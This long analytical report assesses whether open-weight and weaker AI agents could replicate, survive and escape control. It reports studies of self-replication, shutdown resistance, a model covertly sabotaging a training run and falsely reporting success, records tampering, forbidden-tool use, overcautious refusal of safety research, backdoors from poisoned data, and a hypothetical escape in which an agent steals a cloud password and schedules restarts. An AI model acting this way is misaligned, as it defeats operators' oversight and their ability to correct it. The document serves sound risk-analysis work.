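Weaker models earn less, but they can also be much cheaper to run. One of AISI's long cyber tests used 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At advertised prices, that many tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 (an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai) and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model. An agent that used as many every day would need to earn about $31,000 a year to run on Claude, $17,000 on GLM or $430 on DeepSeek. An agent on stolen computing power would pay nothing until the owner noticed. Lower capability therefore may not prevent an agent from supporting itself.

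AISI's RepliBench tests the separate parts of self-replication: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and staying there. In the first results, from spring 2025, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of nine families. This is a generous standard, because a model with a 7% chance of success on each independent attempt would meet it.

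AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives later, higher figures for 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two frontier models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models did best at getting money and computing power and worst at copying themselves and keeping their access. AISI judged these models unlikely to succeed in real conditions and had no evidence of any model trying to replicate spontaneously. *SOCK (2025)*, a benchmark for self-replication, cites earlier work in which more capable models got further through replication tasks, so this skill seems to improve with general ability.

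Another threshold applies to a population of copies, which survives only if new copies appear faster than people remove old ones. If the number of copies doubles every four days, defenders have to remove half of them in that time to hold the number steady. Below the threshold, the population dies out even if individual copies are quite skilled.

The most recent evidence is *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* by Zhou and Freeman (2026), two Anthropic researchers. They found that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole self-replication process in simplified tests. Models with 30 billion weights or fewer managed many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2 at this by the end of 2026. They expect any such replicator to be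 slow, with a doubling time of days, but hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off.

*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines on a test network in four of five trials. It also quotes Gregory Kurtzer, head of the software company CIQ, who thinks the researchers engineered the experiment to succeed. The researchers' software started the agents, their instructions told the agents to spread, and the target machines required no login. These are good reasons not to treat the result as evidence that models would spread unprompted or get past ordinary security. But they do not explain why small models failed under the same favourable conditions, or why the gap between small and large models has been narrowing.

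A small model acting alone will achieve little if it can't combine the steps, even if it can do most of them. But a person who deliberately releases an agent could do the missing parts, so partial ability is more dangerous in a deliberate release than in an accident.

### Resisting shutdown

Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* describes tests in which AI models circumvented attempts to deactivate them or sabotaged their shutdown code. These results are evidence of a tendency to resist shutdown more than an ability to prevent it. A model that disables a shutdown program has not stopped its owner from unplugging the machine or the hosting company from closing the account.

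Partial success at resisting shutdown is not much use to an agent with only one copy, since one working off switch is enough to end it. An agent with copies elsewhere can lose a machine and keep running without resisting at all. Replication therefore probably matters more for survival than resistance does.

Weak models can run in far more places than frontier models, which gives them an advantage. Nolan notes that some frontier models may have more than five trillion weights and have to run in data centres, where their developers can monitor them and shut them down. No company controls all the places where a model with a few billion weights can run. The more capable model may still be better at avoiding detection.

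### Improving itself

Some kinds of self-improvement take only modest ability. In the Anthropic tests that Nolan describes, small models left notes for later copies. The first copies succeeded at one setup task 45% of the time, and the best later generation succeeded 84% of the time, with no change to the models' weights. An agent that can only learn this way might become more reliable at a fixed task, but it would not become a frontier model.

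Training a stronger successor is much harder. According to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Anthropic's Jack Clark argued in June that AI systems could soon design, build and train more capable successors on their own. If the strongest models could not yet do this, weaker ones were further from being able to.

Even an agent with this ability would need hardware to train on. Anthropic expects the progress of fully self-improving AI to depend almost entirely on available computing power, according to Tom's Hardware. A runaway agent with a few rented machines would therefore improve more slowly than a lab with equally skilled models and several data centres. It could catch up only if it had far more efficient methods or the labs slowed down.

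### How long the lag lasts

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026. Raschka compared models using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale, and measured the time since a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched the level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best US open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a stronger open-weight model appears. The measure leaves out unreleased models, so the lag behind what the labs run internally may be longer.

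The lag also seems longer for skills closer to those an escape would need. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) reports this larger gap, based on an index of hacking and security skills. That July, AISI had measured a lag of four months on short, separate cyber tasks and just under seven on long, multi-step attacks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The long attacks are more like an escape, but AISI considers them weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. AISI also thinks its testing slightly understated what the open models could do.

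Models small enough for a home computer are further behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that they match frontier performance within a year or less. Zhou and Freeman's forecast is roughly consistent with this. GLM-5.2's cyber skills were similar to those of closed models released between November 2025 and February 2026, so small models that caught up with it at the end of 2026 would be 10 to 13 months behind the frontier. That is still less than the 14-month lag the outsiders needed to break even on the gentle curve in the worked example.

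It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. Mozilla estimates that time horizons double every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, which would close the gap in under a year if both rates held. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months on its broad capability index in the first part of 2026, up from the three months it had found in October 2025.

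### Why abilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains the general pattern through the falling cost of training. It treats an AI model's performance as a function of how much the developer spends on computing power. As chips become cheaper and algorithms more efficient, every developer can get better performance for the same spending.

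The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so many more people could afford it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys a better model over time. Developers with the largest budgets also benefit, so they stay ahead and tend to discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones.

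Some of the rates that Pilz and colleagues cite give a sense of how long the access effect takes. The computing needed for a given result in image recognition halved about every nine months, and chips for AI doubled in performance per dollar about every two years. Together, those trends halve the cost of training about every six and a half months. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would then reach the leader's current level in about 22 months. (Language models may not follow the same rates.)

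That is much longer than the lags that Raschka and Epoch AI measured. One reason for the difference is that a hobbyist doesn't have to train anything. A well-funded company reaches a level of performance a few months after the leader and releases the weights, which everyone else can then download. Pilz and colleagues point out that such a release removes the investment barrier. The short lag therefore depends on a few companies continuing to release their best models. If they stopped, the lag for everyone else would probably lengthen towards the one implied by the access effect, although the weights already released would remain available.

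The leaders' advantage also shrinks in tasks with a performance ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of recognising handwritten digits, where programs passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and further progress hardly matters. Surviving on neglected, poorly secured devices may be a similar task. If so, extra ability adds little once a model is good enough, and the access effect eventually makes such models common. But surviving a determined response has no such ceiling if the defenders' AI keeps improving.

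### Old weights can gain new abilities

The lag figures compare models roughly as they were at release, but anyone with the weights can keep working on them. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 in August. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the two share a base model and that every gain came from post-training, the training that follows the main run. By October, GLM-5.3 was the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index. This doesn't show that a hobbyist could have done the same, because Z.ai had far more expertise and computing power.

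Other methods are much cheaper. When Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, nobody outside the labs had a good method for making such a model reason at length before answering. By February 2025, researchers had published a set of only 1,000 worked examples that could teach this through fine-tuning, and people could apply it to weights they had downloaded months earlier. AISI also found that small open models post-trained specifically for persuasion could rival larger, more expensive models at it. An agent that needed people's money or help could use that skill.

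Scaffolds can have a comparable effect without any change to the weights. On a standard set of software engineering problems, AISI found that the best scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40% in late 2024, when the gain from scaffolding was largest. Historically, new base models with minimal scaffolding had not matched the previous generation's best agents. The gain from scaffolding had shrunk in AISI's most recent testing, but AISI couldn't determine why.

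A test at release gives only a lower bound on what someone may later get a model to do. Later gains presumably have limits, since fine-tuning won't give an eight-billion-weight model everything a trillion-weight model can do. But if survival requires a fixed level of capability, an old model can reach that level even while it falls further behind the frontier. This could happen years after release, when the original developer no longer studies the model and cannot recall it.

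### Scarce computing power

Weights are easy to copy, but the open-weight models with the shortest lag are the ones that the fewest people have the hardware to run. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Even compressed to half a byte per weight, it would take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, while each of the cheap television boxes in the Anthropic study had four gigabytes.

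A runaway agent would face the same constraint, because each copy of a large model needs a cluster of expensive chips. Someone will eventually notice an unpaid bill or a missing machine. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than supply. If so, an agent would have to outbid paying customers or steal capacity that its owners want to use.

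Computing power also affects how capable each copy is, because agents often get further when they can spend more tokens on a task. An agent short of computing power can run a few copies well or many badly. It can save money by switching to a smaller model, but it loses some of the skill it needs to stay hidden. These constraints reduce the number of copies and how long they last, but may not eliminate them, and a small population that nobody can find may still count as unrecoverable.

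### Would a self-sustaining agent be dangerous?

Researchers on AI safety forums disagree about how much it would matter if modestly capable agents could support and copy themselves. Sceptics argue that this takes relatively little skill. Buying computing power requires only roughly the skills of a competent software engineer, whereas the most plausible routes to catastrophe involve expert or superhuman hacking. They expect agents to be able to survive well before any can do catastrophic damage, by which time the labs and their defenders should have much stronger systems.

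They also argue that growth would be self-defeating. The more copies an agent runs, the more computing power it has to obtain and the easier it is to detect. It might be hard to stop the agent from making money through crime, but easier to stop it from spending that money on large numbers of specialised chips.

Others doubt that people could remove such agents completely. Chips are scattered around the world, sellers' checks on customers vary, and governments have often failed to eliminate criminal hacking groups despite great effort. An agent that operated as many small, independent groups might be similarly persistent. Even so, some of these skeptics don't expect runaway agents to gain more than a small share of the world's computing power, and don't consider mass replication by fairly unintelligent agents a leading threat.

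Much of the disagreement is about what happens at the frontier in the meantime. If the labs keep advancing quickly, an agent with little computing power falls behind and becomes less important. If governments slow the labs down, the agent has time to improve, and its existence might make the slowdown harder to maintain. One participant guessed that powerful AIs at large would make a serious slowdown 20% less likely to work. The sceptics reply that a world able to coordinate on slowing the labs could also restrict runaway agents' access to chips. That seems too optimistic, because a few large companies are much easier to find than agents that are hiding.

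Open-weight releases complicate the sceptics' argument that a surviving agent would fall behind. If the agent could replace its weights with those of a newer open model, it could follow the frontier at the usual lag without doing its own research, as long as its hardware could run the new model. But that model might not have the old one's goals, and might not continue the project.

Anthropic's safety policy has come to give self-replication less weight. The policy once listed it among the abilities that would require Anthropic's second-strictest level of protection. Anthropic later reduced it to a checkpoint, and in February 2026 removed it from the thresholds for that level, according to Live in the Future. Zhou and Freeman published their warning about small models eight months later.

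People on both sides of the dispute accept that an agent might do serious harm without being able to survive on its own. A lab might give it broad access to internal systems, and it could misuse that access long before it had the skills to survive outside the lab.

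## How less safety training and testing change a model's behaviour

An accident begins only when an agent does something its operator did not want, whatever its access or skill. The worked example assumed that outsiders' agents start an unauthorised course of action three times as often as the labs' agents (the factor u), because less careful developers presumably make worse-behaved models. Tests from 2025 and 2026 allow a rough check of that figure.

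Many safety tests, though, measure harmful compliance, in which a model carries out a harmful request. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, distinguish this from agentic misalignment, in which a model pursues its own aims against the user's instructions. Helping a company founder hide a payment from investors is harmful compliance, while secretly disabling the operator's experiment is agentic misalignment. Harmful compliance matters for deliberate release, because an obedient model will help someone who asks it to spread. In an accident nobody has asked it to, so the relevant measure is how often the model acts against its operator.

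### What safety training changes

Safety training in post-training can make a large difference to a model's behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) reports that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents explaining how Claude should act and why also helped, as did stories about well-behaved AIs. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. A developer in a hurry might well choose this last kind of training, and would end up with a model that looks safer than it is.

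The labs' own training may also change behaviour in fewer situations than it seems to. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Some good behaviour depends on the model recognising that it is being tested. Lynch and colleagues mention an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the chance to blackmail someone. It never did so in the unaltered test, but did so about 7% of the time when researchers suppressed its internal signs of awareness that this was a test.

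Safety training can even give a model values that lead it to act against its operator. Lynch and colleagues showed models a transcript in which another model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked them to label it as compliant or non-compliant. The correct label was clearly "non-compliant". Claude Mythos Preview chose the wrong label 86% of the time when told that a "non-compliant" label would help train future models not to refuse, and 17% of the time when told that a "compliant" label would do so. Under the first prompt, the open-weight models DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 chose the wrong label only 12% and 14% of the time.

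The researchers chose refusals that Claude models tend to approve of, so other models might bend the rules for other causes. Still, a model with less safety training may have fewer principles to defend, which would partly offset its other faults.

### Testing before release

Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, it fine-tuned them to perform malicious tasks to test how dangerous others could make them. DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks without presenting comparable tests, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) noted in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that Z.ai also reported no results on safeguards or agent security for that model. These developers may have run tests they did not publish.

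Some frontier models also go through outside testing before release. AISI tested early versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 for a tendency to sabotage safety research. In an evaluation of four frontier models, AISI found no confirmed sabotage, although two Claude models often refused to help with safety research. Both could tell a test from real use when asked, which makes the lack of confirmed sabotage less reassuring.

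Testing matters more for an open-weight model because its developer cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. In April 2025, outside testers found that an updated version of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

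### Obeying harmful requests

Developers differ most in how readily their models comply with requests they should refuse. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four from US companies. It reports that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for the US models.

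CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker puts instructions in an email, website or other material that an agent will read. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as US frontier models to follow the planted instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords.

GLM-5.2 did better in July 2026. None of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it, and it held out longer against tailored attacks than other open-weight models did, though not as long as closed US models. It also refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) without a stated malicious purpose.

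A hijacked agent acts against its operator on an attacker's instructions, so the twelvefold difference is mainly evidence about misuse. It is weak evidence of how often a DeepSeek model would act against its operator with no attacker involved.

### Acting against the operator

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering 24 models and 904 scenarios. Each model went through simulated conversations in which behaving well had a downside, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored the results from 1 to 5. Closed models averaged 4.05 and open-weight models 3.41. The nine lowest-scoring models were all open-weight, but gpt-oss-120b, also open-weight, came seventh, ahead of xAI's Grok 4.1 and three of Google's four Gemini models. That suggests the gap comes from how much work a developer puts into safety rather than from open weights as such.

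Most of these scenarios are about honesty, manipulation and harmful requests. The models differed least on corrigibility, which includes accepting correction and shutdown. The gap between the best and worst models was 0.80 points, compared with 2.46 points on manipulation and over 3.6 points on long-running sabotage. Self-preservation was the only one of the 37 behaviours that did not tend to improve along with the rest, so a good overall score is poor evidence that a model will let people shut it down.

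*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested disobedience more directly in 12 models. Each agent had a task and two tools for completing it, a safe one that always returned an error and one that its instructions explicitly forbade. Simulated colleagues and managers then sent up to 12 increasingly urgent messages, for example about a deadline or lost revenue, and the researchers recorded whether the agent ever used the forbidden tool.

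OpenAI's o3 used the forbidden tool in 10.5% of scenarios, and Alibaba's small open-weight Qwen 3 8B used it in 75.2%. But Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro used it in 79.0%, and the open-weight Qwen 2.5 32B, at 22.9%, used it less often than five of the eight closed models. When asked, nearly all the models said they were not allowed to use the tool.

Much of the best models' advantage depended on the forbidden tool having an alarming name. When the tool had a harmless-sounding name but kept its warnings, o3's rate rose to 40.3% and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 12.2% to 47.1%. Qwen 3 8B's rose only to 80.0%. Safety training had apparently taught some models to avoid dangerous-sounding words more than dangerous actions, and real commands that can wreck a database often have ordinary names.

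The 2026 tests by Lynch and colleagues include newer models and measure both kinds of behaviour. Each model was run 20 times in each scenario. In one scenario, a founder who is closing a company asks an agent to alter records that could reveal a suspicious $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 in 17. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, but Grok 4.3 did in 19 runs.

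In another scenario, an agent at an AI lab has objected to a training run because it would remove a model's ability to withdraw its consent, and the project's leaders have overruled the objection. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the training in 19 of 20 test runs, 11 of them covertly. In one covert case, it found that the training program would load a local file without checking it, planted a file full of zeros, and reported that the training had succeeded. DeepSeek V4 interfered in eight test runs and Kimi K2.6 in about half, almost always openly. So did several Claude models, including Opus 4.6 in 13 runs.

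The table shows simple averages across the models in each group.

| Test | Closed models | Open-weight models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored below 4 out of 5 (Petrova and Burden) | 26% | 44% | 1.7 |
| Used forbidden tool, no pressure (Sehwag and colleagues) | 14% | 28% | 2.0 |
| Used forbidden tool under pressure | 43% | 55% | 1.3 |
| Same, with a harmless-sounding name | 62% | 69% | 1.1 |
| Tampered with records for the user (Lynch and colleagues) | 37% | 93% | 2.5 |
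| Interfered with the operator's training run | 41% | 48% | 1.2 |

Lynch and colleagues warn against using their results to rank models, because they refined the scenarios against particular models until they found failures. Most of those models were closed, so the rates for closed models are probably too high. This makes the large gap in record tampering more convincing and the small gap in interference less convincing. They also tested only two open-weight models.

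The invented ratio of 3 therefore looks somewhat high for acting against the operator, but correcting it changes little. Lowering it to 1.2 reduces the overall break-even ratio from 3,000 to 1,200 and shortens the break-even lag on the gentle curve by about a month and a half. Comparing o3 with Qwen 3 8B under pressure gives a ratio of about 7, which lengthens the lag by roughly the same amount. The gap might be wider in everyday use than in tests designed to provoke failure, since it was wider without pressure (2.0) than with it (1.3).

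Frontier labs also differ widely. In October 2025 Anthropic published results from Petri, a tool in which one AI model plays out scenarios with another and a third scores the transcript. Across 111 scenarios, average scores for misaligned behaviour ranged from about 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 to about 0.44. Kimi K2 was near the top, but so were Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) found that newer frontier models generally behaved better than their predecessors. Grok 4 stood out for taking unrequested actions and then misrepresenting them. The results warrant some caution because Anthropic developed the test and its own models do well on it. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to a non-profit.

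### When other people modify the model

Released weights often pass through several rounds of fine-tuning by different people. Casper and colleagues point out that any round can introduce harmful behaviour, and that whoever runs the model can easily switch off filters that run outside it. They also report that good behaviour is hard to make permanent. Leaving whole areas of science out of a model's training data can durably limit what it knows, but similar filtering does not seem to make it reliably refuse harmful requests over the long term.

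Some people deliberately remove a model's safeguards. Özcan and colleagues count thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" models on Hugging Face, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss. These models obey requests that the original would refuse. It is less clear whether they are more likely to act against their operators. They may be less likely to, because ethical objections drove much of the interference that Lynch and colleagues saw. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 did not cover any abliterated models.

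Accidental damage is harder to predict. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and some of them began giving hostile or harmful answers to unrelated questions. If this happened easily, a start-up that trained a well-behaved model on flawed examples could make it behave badly in general without noticing.

Later work suggests that the effect of fine-tuning on insecure code depends heavily on the model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compared 12 open-weight models after fine-tuning on insecure and on secure code, with two training runs for all but one. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, two of the largest, became more misaligned in both runs. Three others gave mixed results, and none of the models with eight billion weights or fewer showed a significant effect.

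*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which fine-tuned eight open-weight models on several sets of examples, found no clear relationship between a model's size and how much its behaviour changed. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, while Ministral-3-14B changed the most. But Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points of general capability, so some of its bad answers may reflect lost capability rather than misalignment. Most careless fine-tuning probably does not produce a broadly hostile model, but the exceptions are hard to predict, and a developer who does no testing will not know whether their model is one of them.

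Adding good examples is not a dependable fix either. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke and colleagues (November 2026) studied small models trained on deliberately corrupted data. When they mixed in clean, contrasting examples, corrupted data that did little by itself could create a hidden backdoor, meaning bad behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. One plausible explanation is that the contrast teaches the model when to misbehave. A developer who ran only ordinary tests would see normal behaviour, because the tests would not contain the trigger.

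### Do more capable models misbehave more?

More capable models may be more likely to misbehave, because labs train their best models hard to finish tasks, and a reward for finishing can also reward cheating. If so, outsiders' weaker models would have the advantage of misbehaving less. CAISI looked for cheating in agents' attempts at 40 hacking challenges. GPT-5 solved three by finding the answer online and o3 solved one that way, while DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ solved none that way. This is limited evidence, since there were only four cases and Claude Opus 4 had none either. The count also omits failed attempts to cheat, so it would miss a weaker model that looked for an answer and didn't find it.

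Capability affects what a misbehaving model can do. Gemini 3.1 Pro could sabotage the training run covertly only because it understood the program well enough to find the unchecked file. A weaker model with the same objection might have had to refuse or cancel the job, which the team would have noticed.

Neither study's overall correlation shows that stronger models behave worse. Among 19 of the models that Petrova and Burden tested, the general alignment score rose with capability, with a correlation of 0.72, so capability accounts for about half of the variation. Sehwag and colleagues found almost no correlation (about 0.10) between use of the forbidden tool and a popular ranking of chat models. The results may differ because handling a difficult conversation well takes skill, whereas choosing between two working tools takes hardly any. The labs with the most capable models also tend to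 spend the most on safety training, which would produce a correlation even if capability itself had no effect.

Weaker models might also fail in a less dangerous way, by making random mistakes instead of pursuing a plan. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by giving models the same task many times and splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

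Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, as when it picks the same wrong answer every time. Variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Incoherence is variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0 (always wrong in the same way) to 1 (no consistent error).

A more incoherent model does not necessarily make more random errors, because incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.10, of which 0.06 is variance, and a large model has an error of 0.04, of which 0.03 is variance. The large model is more incoherent (75% against 60%), but it has half as much random error and a quarter as much consistent error.

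Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors on science questions, coding tasks and safety questions became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. Within Alibaba's Qwen3 family, larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were about as incoherent or more so, though that trend was noisy. Stronger models can therefore fail randomly too. A long escape would be hard for any current model. Hägele and colleagues predict that capable AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

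That is somewhat reassuring about k, since an agent that behaves erratically is unlikely to get through a long series of steps. It is less reassuring about u, because one erratic command can delete a database. An agent that behaves inconsistently between runs may also still follow a plan within a run. Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the training run in only 11 of 20 attempts, which makes it inconsistent by this measure, but planting the file of zeros was part of a plan. It hid that plan until the project's leader questioned it directly.

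## How careless deployment and missing incident response let a fault grow

Suppose an agent is working overnight to speed up a program and runs out of memory. It finds the password to its operator's cloud account in a settings file, rents a larger machine, copies its tools and notes there, and schedules a task that will restart it if it crashes. Nobody asked it to do any of this, but the agent has no hostile aim and has done little damage so far.

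Whether the fault stays small depends on who is running the agent. The same thing could happen at a frontier lab, at a ten-person firm or on a hobbyist's server. In the formula from the worked example, the difference shows up in d, the chance that something stops the agent in time. Three things determine it:

1 − d = (1 − b) × (1 − n × s)

Here b is the chance that a barrier, such as a missing permission, blocks the fault at the start. If none does, n is the chance that a person or an automatic monitor notices the fault in time, and s is the chance that whichever notices can stop all of it.

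### Permissions and isolation

Either of two barriers would have ended the fault at once, even with everyone asleep. The settings file could have held no password, or one that could not rent machines. The agent could also have been run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no connection to the cloud company.

A lab has security staff who can build a sandbox once and use it for thousands of agents. A small firm usually buys an agent product and gets whatever isolation the seller provides. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents and found sandboxing described for nine. Of the 13 products that automate business tasks, seven had guardrails for the customer to set up but no documented sandboxing. HubSpot's agents, for example, ask for approval by default but can run without it when an event such as a database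 change triggers them. They work mainly on the customer's internal databases, which limits the damage they can do elsewhere.

Many hobbyists use OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that became popular in January 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026), it runs continuously, executes commands and has broad system-level permissions. People connect it to their email and calendars, so it could easily have access to the password in the example. A VentureBeat article reposted by Claw Times describes a chief executive whose OpenClaw assistant kept everything in unencrypted text files.

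On 31 January 2026, Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 copies of OpenClaw that anyone could reach from the internet, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. By default, OpenClaw accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, and its documentation recommends a secure tunnel for remote use. Most of the exposed copies still required an access token. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that the security-rating firm SecurityScorecard later found 40,214 exposed copies and judged 63% of the deployments it observed to be vulnerable.

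These counts show whether outsiders can get in, which is different from whether an agent can get out. Like the earlier Ollama scan, they also miss everyone who set the software up properly. But they do suggest that tens of thousands of people gave an always-on agent wide permissions and skipped basic precautions. Some of them seem to have listened to warnings. CyberDesserts (2026), in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*, reports that exposure had fallen sharply from its February peak by the end of March, when Censys confirmed 63,070 live copies. (That figure is higher than the earlier ones, presumably because the methods differ.)

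### Noticing the fault

If no barrier stops the agent, someone has to notice the extra machine. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine large AI companies, describes how OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents. A second model reads each agent's full conversation, including its reasoning and tool use, and alerts staff to actions that may go against the user's intent. Such a monitor could flag the rented machine within minutes. Anthropic has promised to collect logs of all critical AI development and have AI analyse them.

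A monitor does not guarantee quick detection. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) traced unauthorised agent activity, some of it linked to OpenAI, back to at least March, but they could not publish the evidence until September.

The small firm might not notice a fault until an engineer looks at the cloud account on Monday, and the hobbyist might not notice until the monthly bill arrives. Staufer and colleagues found that ten of the 30 agents gave users a detailed record of their actions, which helps only if someone reads it, while 12 offered either no usage monitoring or only a notice that the user had reached a limit.

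Outsiders could notice the fault first, for instance if the agent overloads a website, but they may not know whom to contact. Only seven of the 30 agents publish stable details that let a website recognise them, and six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. ChatGPT Agent is the only one that signs its requests cryptographically, so a website can confirm where they came from.

Delay also makes the agent harder to stop. Suppose it gets into one more account or machine every six hours, and the operator has a 95% chance of finding each one. There is one to find after six hours, but ten after a 60-hour weekend, when the chance of finding them all is about 60%. If the operator misses one that contains the restart task, the agent restarts.

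### Stopping it

Hobbyists have one advantage here because they can unplug their computers without asking anybody. An employee who sees an alert at three in the morning may not have the authority to shut down a service that customers are using, and the product may not make it easy. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four others had no documented way, even though they act autonomously, and some business platforms don't let the customer stop one agent without stopping them all.

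Company safety policies cover stopping a dangerous model in more detail than stopping a single misbehaving agent. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares 12 published policies, of which nine include conditions for halting a model's deployment and eight for halting its development. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. It also reports that it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executives.

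In the example, the rented machine keeps running after the operator switches off the original. To stop the agent, the operator also has to cancel the cloud password and any others the agent could read, end the sessions already open, and delete the rented machine. If the operator saves a new password in the same settings file while the agent can still read it, the agent gets that password too.

A lab's security team probably has a list of the passwords each agent can use. A small firm may discover that its product relies on the same password as its agent, so cancelling the password would take the product offline. Someone then has to decide whether cutting off the agent is worth the outage. A hobbyist who gave the agent access to their email has a bigger problem, because the agent can use it to reset the passwords of most of their other accounts.

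The fullest account of emergency preparations in the AI Safety Index comes from Z.ai, which received an overall grade of D−. Z.ai reported in a survey that it had tested rolling a model back to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, had run a live emergency drill in the past year, and had a named incident commander with a round-the-clock duty roster. OpenAI reported that it could withdraw or restrict models quickly and had staff on call, but did not mention a drill. Anthropic referred the institute to its published policies. The institute could not verify the companies' answers, and the companies may differ more in their willingness to report preparations in a survey than in the preparations themselves.

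### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

Z.ai can return a model to an earlier version only on machines it controls. Once it has released the weights, every downloaded copy is a complete model that runs without contacting the company. Z.ai can publish a corrected version, but each owner has to choose to install it. Because people pass copies on, the company has no list of everyone who has one, and it cannot disable the copies remotely.

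Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models have "no undo button". They also doubt that licences do much to control how people use the models. Meta's open-weight models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes, even though Meta's licence prohibited military use.

The lack of a recall matters little in a single accident where the hobbyist's agent has not spread. Its owner can delete the misbehaving copy, even if a million others exist. A recall would matter if the agent had copied its weights to machines its owner can't reach, or if the fault were in the model itself, so that every owner had it. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a warning and hope that people read it.

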